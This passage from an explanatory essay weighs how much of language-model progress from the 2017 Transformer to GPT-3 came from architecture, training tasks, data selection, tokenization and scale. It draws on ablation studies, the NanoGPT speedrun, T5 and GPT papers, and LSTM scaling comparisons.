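The rankings changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, was slightly ahead of the standard design at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Lightweight convolution nearly matched the Transformer at small sizes but almost stopped improving as it grew. The Switch Transformer got worse at its largest size, but Tay and colleagues had scaled that model badly and advised readers not to take the result too seriously.

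Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the relationship between compute and performance for each design. The standard Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, while the Performer's was 0.25. They concluded that the standard Transformer scales best, even though it wasn't always the best model at a given size.

The version with a gated feed-forward network complicates that conclusion. Its slope was shallower, at 0.49, but its loss was lower than the standard Transformer's at every size except the largest, where they tied. The slope is shallower largely because the loss was already lower at the tiny size, partly because the gated version had 26 million parameters there instead of 16 million. A developer choosing between the two would care about the loss at the intended size, and the slope matters only for guessing the loss at larger sizes.

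A developer could gain a few percent by improving the Transformer, but could waste most of the compute by replacing its attention. The Performer, for example, replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. The large Performer used about nine times as much compute as a small standard Transformer with 60 million parameters, and still had a higher loss, 2.16 against 2.02. The texts were too short for the Performer's main advantage to count, since the approximation saved only about 4 percent of the operations at that size.

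### Did dropping the encoder help?

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of removing the encoder. The paper also introduced T5, the model used in the two experiments above.

A fair comparison between an encoder-decoder and a single-stack model can match compute or parameters, but not both. Each token passes through only one of the encoder-decoder's two stacks, so a model with 12 blocks in each stack uses about as much compute as a single stack of 12, although it has twice as many parameters. Raffel and colleagues trained the following models to fill in missing passages and then fine-tuned them on each task.

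| Layout | Parameters | Compute | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, 12 + 12 blocks | Double | Full | 80.9 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, 6 + 6 blocks | Single | Half | 77.6 | 68.4 | 26.4 |
| Decoder only, 12 blocks | Single | Full | 61.1 | 55.0 | 25.1 |
| Decoder only, two-way attention over the input | Single | Full | 78.9 | 68.1 | 26.4 |

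At equal compute, the decoder alone did worse than the encoder-decoder on all three tests, and by almost 20 points on SQuAD. It even did worse than an encoder-decoder that used half the compute.

Most of the drop in scores came from the mask that hides later tokens, not from the missing stack. The last model in the table has the same number of parameters as the decoder above it, but its mask lets input tokens attend to each other in both directions. This change recovered about 18 of the 20 points lost on SQuAD.

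All these tasks supply a complete input before the output begins, which is where an encoder helps. Raffel and colleagues also trained an encoder-decoder to continue ordinary text. They cut each text at a random point, gave the first part to the encoder and had the decoder predict the rest. With this training, the encoder-decoder still won on SQuAD, 76.0 to 53.8, but both models had been tuned on the task. The T5 comparison didn't measure how well each layout continues text or learns from examples in its input, which is how OpenAI used GPT-3.

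There is no evidence here that removing the encoder improved the network for a given amount of compute, and removing it made the network worse at the kind of task the 2017 Transformer was built for.

### Retraining GPT-2 in seconds

A public contest suggests that the Transformer left more room for improvement than the results so far indicate. In 2024 Karpathy published code that trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. This took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. In the contest, known as the NanoGPT speedrun or modded-nanoGPT, people try to reach the same loss on the same hardware in less time.

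*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a record of 6.7 seconds on October 28, 2026, down from 39.9 seconds, which made it 400 times as fast as the original. The sixfold improvement came from a lookup table, built on the machine's mostly idle CPUs, that lists which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

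This is a real improvement in the method, but it owes as much to additional text and additional hardware as to a better network. For a question about architecture, the earlier records are more informative. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) labels each of the first ten by type, and multiplying the speed-ups within each type gives this breakdown of the fall from 45 minutes to 7.8:

| Type of change | Examples | Speed-up |
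|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Squared ReLU, normalized queries and keys, extra skip connections | 2.15 |
| Position encodings and learning rate | Rotary encodings, in the same record as a tuned learning rate | 1.43 |
| Optimizer | Muon, a new alternative to Adam | 1.41 |
| Code, libraries and number formats | Newer PyTorch, less precise numbers | 1.33 |

The labels are rough, since some of the records under "architecture" also changed the initialization or the optimizer's momentum. But changes to the network's design seem to have contributed more than any other type of change.

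One of the changes reversed OpenAI's choice, carried over from the 2017 Transformer, to use a single matrix both to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Giving each job its own matrix cut the time from 12.0 minutes to 10.8. Later competitors went back to a single matrix and saved another 2.5 percent, though the same record also retuned the low-precision arithmetic. They then cut the time further by starting with one matrix and splitting it two-thirds of the way through training, along with other changes. Whether this modification helps seems to depend on the rest of the setup, as Narang and colleagues suspected of modifications in general.

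### Fewer operations or faster code?

The contest measures running time, and a program can run faster without doing less computation. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by rewriting kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. The network and its training stayed the same. Another time, upgrading the software library PyTorch saved four seconds.

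In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and tried to separate the savings from fewer operations from all other savings. Before the records of autumn 2026, the total improvement was about 30-fold. Gundlach attributed almost all of it to fewer operations and a factor of about 1.1 to everything else. Architecture was again the largest category.

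The 1.1 looks too low next to the 1.33 in the table above, which covers only the first ten records, but both could be right. A new component often runs inefficiently at first, and engineers later recover the lost time. One early record, for example, came from spreading the extra work that Muon had created across the GPUs. Faster code would then partly offset the slowdowns that better algorithms introduce, leaving little net gain from the code itself. The FLOP estimates are also approximate, so the exact split is uncertain.

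A separate track of the contest comes closer to isolating the effect of the training recipe. It counts training steps instead of seconds, and competitors may change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best AI agent reached the target in 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. If the batch size stays the same, people have cut the training tokens needed on this track by about a fifth without changing the network.

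Karpathy's own project, nanochat, targets the average score of the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 benchmarks. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's training run cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat beat the score in 3.04 hours for about $73. A copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify lists a 2.76-hour run from February 2026 that saved time mainly by doubling the batch size.

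This 600-fold fall in cost is much harder to attribute than the speedrun's gains, because the hardware and the training text also changed. Gundlach estimates that computing became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. That leaves a factor of roughly 50 for better text, a better training recipe, a better network and faster code combined.

### Gains that nobody had found

Most of the speedrun's architectural changes would have run on 2019 computers. Squaring the output of a ReLU, for example, takes one more multiplication per entry, and OpenAI could have added it to GPT-2 in a line of code. A network of GPT-2's size could therefore have learned far more efficiently than it did, and a good part of that gain would have come from architecture.

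The size of the opportunity depends on how many of the tricks work outside the contest. Patel and Han found only a 3.7-fold gain from six years of published model recipes, which suggests much of the 30-fold improvement comes from tailoring the program to one network size, one dataset and one target. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has noted that some of the changes are unlikely to work in larger models. But Gundlach found that the gains at 1.5 billion parameters were only slightly smaller than at 124 million.

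The gains also took a lot of computing to find. In *Prime Intellect's Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun (2026)*, AI agents used 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs for the step-counting track and lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Competitors can run this many experiments because each run is now so short. The same experiments would have taken far longer in 2019, so OpenAI had good reason to use its computers to train a larger model instead.

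### Does architecture matter, then?

Narang and colleagues' results suggest that the Transformer was already a good design and that most changes to a good design make it worse. If architecture didn't matter, the unsuccessful variants would have matched the baseline, but many did much worse. For example, replacing the ReLU activation function with SELU raised the loss by 6 percent, which is equivalent to losing at least half of the compute.

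Narang and colleagues' baseline also already included pre-norm and a newer method of encoding positions, because both had proved effective. Successful modifications thus stop being candidates and become part of the baseline that later candidates have to beat. SwiGLU, for example, was in the baseline by the time *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 19 newer modifications.

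Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, tested architectural modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared their average scores on 12 benchmarks. Only two modifications produced gains that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the larger gain was 0.9 percentage points. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

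Their protocol, like that of Narang and colleagues, favours the established design. They trained every model with the same settings, and HybridNorm might have trained successfully with different ones. They also tested a simplified version of HyperConnections, because their shared code couldn't support the full one. Tuning each design separately would have been fairer to the new ones, but it would have been unclear whether any gain came from the design or the tuning.

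Such tests can't detect small improvements either. When Narang and colleagues retrained their baseline with different random seeds, the loss typically varied by about 0.2 percent, equivalent to a change of about 5 percent in compute by Kaplan's exponent. Most speedrun records since 2025 have saved less than that. Fifty changes that each save 2 percent would together make training 2.7 times as fast, but these tests could miss all of them.

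The effect of size is harder to judge because the evidence conflicts. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, most modifications performed worse relative to the standard Transformer as models grew. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, all seven of the promising modifications that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters had a larger advantage there than at 1.2 billion. One combination rose from seventh place to first, and its advantage grew from 0.3 points to 1.7. However, they trained each of these larger models only once, so an unlucky run for the baseline could explain part of the increase.

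Pre-norm is the clearest example from the period of a change whose benefit a fixed-scale test can miss. It would have counted as a failure in a translation test at the original depth with the usual settings, because its advantage appeared when people built deeper networks.

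## How much came from the training task and the text?

Tests that hold scale fixed usually also hold the training task and the text fixed, but OpenAI changed both. The task changed from translation to continuing text, and the text changed from unpublished novels to web pages, then to a weighted mixture of five sources.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their network on pairs of sentences to estimate p(translation | source sentence), so every example needed a human translator. A GPT model estimates p(next token | earlier tokens). It can train on almost any document, because the document itself contains the correct answer at every position. The supply of translations therefore no longer limited the training data. But the resulting model only continues text, so developers needed a way to get useful work from it. For GPT-1 they used fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of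 one task. For GPT-2 and GPT-3 they wrote prompts, texts whose likely continuation is the answer.

### GPT-1 without pre-training, and without the Transformer

To fine-tune GPT-1, Radford and colleagues added one new matrix at the top of the network, which turns the last token's vector into a score for each possible answer. They then trained the whole network on the labelled examples, usually in three passes. Every task had to fit into a single sequence of tokens. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a special token in between. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the model once for each option and compared the scores. They also kept the original task in the loss, at half weight:

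fine-tuning loss = loss on the labelled answers + 0.5 × loss on predicting the text

The resulting system beat the best published results on 9 of 12 datasets. To find out why, Radford and colleagues removed or replaced one ingredient at a time and averaged the scores on eight tasks. The table shows this average and the scores on three of the tasks: judging how similar two sentences are (STS-B), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

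| Version | Average | STS-B | CoLA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-1 | 74.7 | 82.0 | 45.4 | 81.8 |
| No text prediction during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 83.2 | 47.9 | 81.1 |
| LSTM instead of the Transformer | 69.1 | 71.8 | 30.3 | 73.7 |
| No pre-training | 59.9 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 75.7 |

Skipping pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to continue text, lowered the score by 14.8 points. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design, lowered it by 5.6. An LSTM with pre-training therefore beat a Transformer without it by about 9 points. In this comparison, the most direct one of task and architecture from the period, the training task mattered more than the architecture.

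The effects varied a lot by task, though. STS-B and CoLA account for two-thirds of the loss from skipping pre-training, and STS-B has only about 5,700 labelled examples. On MNLI, which has about 392,000, using the LSTM lowered the score by 8.1 points, more than the 6.1 points lost by skipping pre-training, which is the opposite of the pattern in the averages. Pre-training seems to have helped most where labelled examples were scarce.

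Both ablations change more than one thing. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units, or about 23 to 34 million weights if its input vectors had 768 to 2,048 entries. GPT-1's blocks have 85 million, so some of the 5.6 points may reflect size rather than design. Skipping pre-training removed the new task, the books and nearly all of the training compute, so the 14.8 points measure their combined effect. Radford and colleagues also didn't report results for an LSTM without pre-training, which would have shown whether the Transformer gained more from the new task than the LSTM did.

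### From fine-tuning to prompting

The GPT-1 paper already contains a primitive form of prompting. To classify a sentence as positive or negative without fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Such tricks worked better as pre-training went on.

For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues argued that learning to predict text should also teach a model to perform tasks. A translation exercise can be written as ordinary text, with an instruction, an English sentence and its French version, so the loss on the French is part of the loss on the whole text. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict the French as well as possible, and so would have learned to translate without being trained specifically for it. No real model predicts text that well,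 but in preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit training.

The argument requires text in which people perform the tasks. Web pages contain such passages, for example a news story that quotes a politician in French and then translates the quote into English. OpenAI attributed these natural demonstrations to the diversity of GPT-2's training text.

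Translation is the only task on which we can compare the 2017 model with its successors. All the scores below are for the same English–French test set, although the groups may have computed BLEU slightly differently.

| Model | English to French | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017), trained on 36 million sentence pairs | 41.8 | – |
| GPT-2, with examples in the prompt | 5 | 11.5 |
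| GPT-3, with an instruction only | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, with 64 examples in the prompt | 32.6 | 39.2 |

Despite its size, GPT-3 scored 9 points lower than the 2017 model when translating into French. It scored 29.7 when translating into German, against 28.4 for the 2017 model, but on a different test set. The change of training task partly sacrificed performance on translation, the original task, but it gave OpenAI one model that could attempt translation, trivia, arithmetic and summaries.

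We can't credit GPT-3's large improvement over GPT-2 to scale alone, because the training text also changed. OpenAI had removed pages in other languages from GPT-2's text, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French. Brown and colleagues dropped that restriction for GPT-3, and about 7 percent of the words in its training text were not English.

The text of the prompt also affects results, even when the network stays the same. GPT-3 answered 14.4 percent of WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, when given only an instruction. Adding one example raised this to 25.3 percent, and adding as many as would usefully fit in the prompt raised it to 41.5 percent. Prompting still fell well short of fine-tuning on many tests. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

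### From novels to a filtered web

OpenAI trained GPT-1, released in 2018, on a collection of books called BooksCorpus. The One Billion Word Benchmark is about the same size, but its sentences are in random order. Radford and colleagues wanted long continuous passages, from which a model can learn how one part of a text depends on another.

GPT-2's results on that benchmark later showed how much the match between training text and test text can matter. The model set records on seven of eight language modelling datasets without training on any of them. The exception was One Billion Word, where its perplexity was 42.2, compared with 21.8 for the best earlier model. Radford and colleagues blamed the benchmark's shuffled sentences and the size of its training set, which helped models that had trained on it.

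OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, starting from 45 million links that Reddit users had upvoted. Its researchers removed duplicates, did some further cleaning and dropped all Wikipedia pages, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia. This left 40 gigabytes of text.

GPT-3 needed far more, so Brown and colleagues turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI had rejected for GPT-2 because of its quality. They improved it in three steps:

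1. They filtered the pages by their similarity to text they already trusted.
2. They removed near-duplicate documents, within each source and across sources.
3. They added better sources: a larger version of WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia.

Together, filtering and deduplication cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3 percent of the original.

The filter was a simple classifier. Brown and colleagues trained it to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl pages, and it gave every page a score between 0 and 1. They then drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. With their settings, the chance of keeping a page is:

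p(keep) = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

The filter always kept a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5 and 0.2 percent at 0. The filter was deliberately random because a strict cut-off would have removed every page that looked unlike the trusted sources.

The approved Reddit links therefore influenced GPT-3 in two ways, as training text and as part of the classifier's standard for good writing. Brown and colleagues report that filtering lowered the loss on several kinds of text outside the training collection, but they don't say by how much.

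They also sampled the sources unequally:

| Source | Tokens | Share of the collection | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

(The published numbers don't fit together perfectly. For WebText2, 22 percent of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes, not 2.9.)

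WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia supplied about 100 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. They would have supplied about 20 billion if OpenAI had sampled each source in proportion to its size. Brown and colleagues accepted slight overfitting to the repeated text in exchange for better text on average. They based the sampling weights on their opinion of each source, and the paper doesn't include a model trained on the same sources in proportion to size, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the weighting helped.

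### Byte-level tokens

OpenAI also changed how it split text into tokens. Byte-pair encoding, which GPT-1 used, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and "th" merges with "e" soon after. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

A starting set that covered Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems, would need more than 130,000 characters before the first merge, over twice the size of GPT-2's whole vocabulary. So Radford and colleagues started from bytes, the units in which computers store text. There are only 256 possible bytes, and they can represent any character. But byte-level models without merging performed worse on WebText.

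Simple merging also wasted vocabulary space by creating separate tokens for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Radford and colleagues therefore prohibited merges between letters and punctuation, but still allowed letters to merge with spaces. GPT-2 could assign a probability to any string, so researchers could test it on any dataset.

Changes in tokenization probably had little effect on performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that byte-pair encoding was in use before the Transformer and that its variants perform much alike. Vaswani and colleagues used it for English–German translation in 2017. GPT-3 used GPT-2's version, which was developed for almost entirely English text, and this may have hurt its translation into Romanian. It scored 21.0 BLEU from English into Romanian and 39.5 in the other direction, and Brown and colleagues suspected the tokenizer was the reason.

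### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

None of OpenAI's papers varies the text while keeping the model the same. Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment does this for the years 2019 to 2025, and its design affects how much confidence to place in the 12-fold gain from text and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes.

Patel and Han used seven model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and seven public text collections, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. They trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size for each combination and budget. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length, so the experiment excludes any gain from changing them. They calculated each gain from the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or text matched the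 older one's score.

Successive gains multiply, so logarithms give a fairer comparison than the ratio of the two gains. On a logarithmic scale, text contributed about 66 percent of the two gains and recipes 34 percent, whereas the ratio makes text look more than three times as important.

Several sources of error remain:

- Benchmark scores are noisy. Patel and Han ran at least three copies of each model for the main curves, but only one for each cell of the full seven-by-seven grid.
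- They tuned little besides the learning rate. For OLMo 2 they used its developers' recommended rates, which may have given the newest recipe an advantage.
- They had to extrapolate the gains for two entries, the GPT-NeoX recipe and a text collection called the Pile.
- The result depends on which recipe and which collection represent each year.

Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about model recipes to be larger than their error bars show. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, code and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The order might have been different on programming questions.

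Patel and Han say the gains from text and recipes are mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But if scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, independent gains would multiply, and the combined gain was well below the product of the two. Perhaps scores rise more slowly near the top, or the two kinds of improvement partly overlap, or noise accounts for some of the gap.

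Even a precise result would apply to 2017–2020 only by analogy, because the experiment's oldest recipe is GPT-2's and its oldest text is a public imitation of WebText. It doesn't test the move from translation pairs to novels, or from novels to the web. GPT-3 also used about 30,000 times as much compute as the experiment's largest runs, and Patel and Han suspect that large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. However, replacing novels with web pages was a more drastic change than most later refinements of web text, so the effect of changing the text between GPT-1 and GPT-2 could have been large.

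Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think this work mainly made more compute usable, by preventing the failures that appear as networks, contexts and computer clusters grow. This fits the history of pre-norm, which did little for shallow translation models but kept deep ones from failing. Experiments with small models miss most of that benefit because small models rarely fail in those ways.

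### Is most "algorithmic" progress really better data?

Beren Millidge made a broader case for data in 2025, arguing that better training data accounts for much of the progress that forecasters often call algorithmic, meaning whatever compute doesn't explain. One example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performed far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though its architecture and training setup were practically identical. Millidge based the argument on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence, and proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new text. Patel and Han later ran roughly that experiment at small scale, and the result mostly supports Millidge.

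Epoch AI largely accepts the argument but doubts that it fully explains the measured progress. Training on the output of other models is one of the most powerful ways to improve data, yet some studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find very fast progress. As a rough guess, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 8 in the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 to better text, a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and faster code. This guess is close to Patel and Han's result but only weakly supports it, because the author chose the factors to multiply to 600.

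Other replies concerned the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, who used experiments to attribute most of the estimated efficiency gain since 2012 to a few changes in algorithms. One reader noted that this seemed to leave a factor of only about 3 for data. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the paper did not claim that data filled the remaining gap or explained broader improvements in capabilities. It had measured gains by loss, not by performance on tasks.

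Suppose a developer replaces half of a web scrape with textbooks. The new model will probably answer exam questions better, but its loss on ordinary web pages may well rise because it has seen fewer of them. Studies that measure loss on a fixed text can therefore miss most of the benefit of better data, while studies that use benchmarks include that benefit and may count it as algorithmic progress.

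Another objection is that an improvement from better data could count as algorithmic if an algorithm produced the data. People raised this about text written by AI models, which was not part of GPT-3's training mixture as OpenAI described it. But OpenAI used an algorithm to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3, so the line between data and algorithms was already blurred in 2020.

### Should better text count as scale?

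Choosing better text should count separately from scaling, even though people commonly call both "more data". OpenAI could have given Wikipedia a sampling weight of 1 percent instead of 3 when training GPT-3, or replaced a bad web page with a good one, without changing the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the compute.

A GPT-3 model with about 1.3 billion parameters correctly answered more than twice as many Natural Questions as GPT-2. If better text counts as scale, this improvement is another success for scaling. Otherwise, some of the credit belongs to the people who chose and filtered the text, though the GPT-3 model probably also processed more tokens.

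The change of task made much of the scaling possible, though it was not itself an increase in scale. The supply of translated sentences was limited, while the web contained far more text than OpenAI could use. With so much text available, OpenAI could also be very selective. Brown and colleagues kept 1.3 percent of Common Crawl and still had about 400 billion tokens, whereas the same cut would have reduced GPT-2's 40 gigabytes to about half a gigabyte.

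## Would the same scaling have worked without the Transformer?

Someone who thinks architecture mattered more can accept all the gains that scale brought from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and still object that developers kept the same architecture after 2017 because the Transformer was the decisive change. On this view, scale and architecture are complements, and more compute improved results because the Transformer could use it well.

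The strength of the objection depends on whether the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, which can be tested. Suppose the Transformer needed a tenth of the compute of older networks at every size. Those networks could then have produced the same results with ten times the compute, a delay of about eight months at the 2017–2020 rate of growth. The objection is much stronger if older networks fall further behind as compute increases.

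### One token at a time

The main alternative in 2017 was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network. It reads a text in order and updates a memory vector at each token:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here gₜ is new information, and the "gates" fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The network calculates the gates from the current token and its own previous output, so it can't process token 500 until it has finished token 499.

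Vaswani and colleagues justified their design by comparing types of layer. The entries below show how each quantity grows with the number of tokens n and the vector length d. For convolutions, k is the number of neighbouring tokens a layer mixes at a time.

| Layer | Arithmetic | Steps that must happen in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² × d | Constant | Constant |
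| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | Constant | Logarithm of n, to base k |

By this count, attention takes less arithmetic than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions. But the count leaves out the matrix multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, and the arithmetic for those also grows with n × d². The more important differences are in the last two columns.

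A Transformer with GPT-3's 96 layers goes through 96 blocks in order, whatever the length of the text. A recurrent network with as many layers would need at least 2,048 + 95 = 2,143 steps to read GPT-3's full context of 2,048 tokens. That count already assumes that the layers overlap, with the second layer starting on the first token while the first layer reads the second token.

That alone would not have made a recurrent GPT-3 impossible. GPUs can process many texts at once, and GPT-3's largest batches held about 1,560 full-length texts. But on a large cluster, each GPU would have only a little work to do at each step before it had to wait for the others. Vaswani and colleagues also noted that memory limits how many texts a machine can process together, which matters most when the texts are long.

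The length of the path between tokens affects what a network can learn. In an LSTM, information from the first token has to survive every later update. If the forget gate fₜ is 0.99 at each step, 37 percent of that information remains after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The gradient shrinks in the same way as it travels back along this path. The network can learn to keep some gates closer to 1, but it still has to store everything in a vector of fixed length. A Transformer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token and can reach any of them in one step.

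### Translation at equal compute

The Transformer did not introduce attention. Google's earlier translation system, GNMT, already combined attention with LSTMs, so the novelty in 2017 was to remove the recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues' English–German results give a first idea of what that achieved:

| System | Type | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
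| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The larger Transformer scored almost 4 points higher than GNMT with the same estimated compute. Like the Transformer, ConvS2S processes all tokens of a text in parallel, but it uses convolutions. It scored slightly higher than GNMT with less than half the compute, yet the base Transformer beat it by 2 points with a third of the compute ConvS2S used. Parallel training therefore seems to explain only part of the Transformer's advantage.

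The compute estimates are based on running time, so they count time when the GPUs were partly idle and overstate the arithmetic done by networks that parallelize poorly. The systems also differed in their training recipes.

### Where in the text the LSTM falls behind

Kaplan and colleagues made a closer comparison for the task that GPT models perform. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, excluding those for the vocabulary. They measured the average loss and also the loss for tokens at different positions in the context.

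The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but did worse on later ones. We would expect this from the difference in path length. Near the start there is little earlier text to use, so a poor memory hardly matters.

The Transformer's loss fell as a power law in the token's position, and it fell faster in larger models. Larger Transformers therefore benefited more from the preceding text, which suggests that a network with a weak memory would miss a benefit that grows with model size. A weak memory could have been especially serious for GPT-3, which learns a task from examples placed earlier in its input. No one trained an LSTM large enough to check. Radford and colleagues' LSTM version of GPT-1 scored 5.6 points lower on average, but they tested only one size.

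### Three networks, many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested directly whether the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They first published the study in November 2025 and have since revised it, and the revised version compares three networks:

- A modern Transformer, with pre-norm, rotary position encodings and a gated feed-forward network (SwiGLU).
- A "retro" Transformer, which reverts four choices: it has post-norm, the 2017 sine and cosine encodings, a GELU feed-forward network and the 2017 style of learning-rate decay.
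- An LSTM with a single layer, based on a strong recipe from 2017.

All three learned to predict the next token of C4, a public collection of web text, using GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

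The retro network is a decoder-only model with GELU, so it is closer to GPT-1 than to the 2017 translation system. The modern network includes several changes that OpenAI had not made by GPT-3. Comparing them therefore covers more than the changes made to the Transformer block from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but it doesn't test the removal of the encoder.

### Small changes that don't multiply

Before comparing sizes, Gundlach and colleagues varied one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

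| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) to AdamW, a variant of Adam | 1.67 |
| Sine and cosine to rotary encodings | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

The individual gains from the four choices that separate the modern Transformer from the retro one multiply to 3.55, but the modern network as a whole was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Reverting one component of a modern Transformer can likewise do more damage than reverting all of them, so ablations exaggerate what each change contributed.

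The combined gain of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across all model sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two. Even 2.7 is a modest gain for changes that took the field several years.

### How a gap grows

To compare the networks across sizes, Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of what even a perfect predictor would score on this text. They then fitted a power law to the rest, using the most efficient runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards:

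| Network | Loss above 1.9, for compute C in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, while the LSTM's is much smaller. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much.

The exponents explain why the gap widened. Going from 5.3 to 4.4 reduces the part above 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. The compute each network needs for that is:

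- Modern Transformer: 1.36^(1/0.093) ≈ 27 times as much as before
- LSTM: 1.36^(1/0.067) ≈ 98 times as much as before

The LSTM's compute requirement grows 98-fold while the Transformer's grows 27-fold, so the gap between them widens by a factor of about 3.6, from 7.9 times to about 28 times, which is close to the reported gap. If both lines stay straight, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the gap 2.4 times as large.

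The same exponents give a rough estimate of what scaling up an LSTM instead would have achieved. Training compute grew about 14,000-fold from the 2017 Transformer to GPT-3, which would reduce the part of the loss above 1.9 by 57 percent for the retro Transformer and 47 percent for the LSTM. Scaling would therefore have worked for LSTMs too, but they would have started from a worse loss and needed a 320,000-fold increase in compute for the same proportional improvement. OpenAI considered GPT-3 too expensive to train a second time, so a run more than 20 times as large was hardly feasible in 2020.

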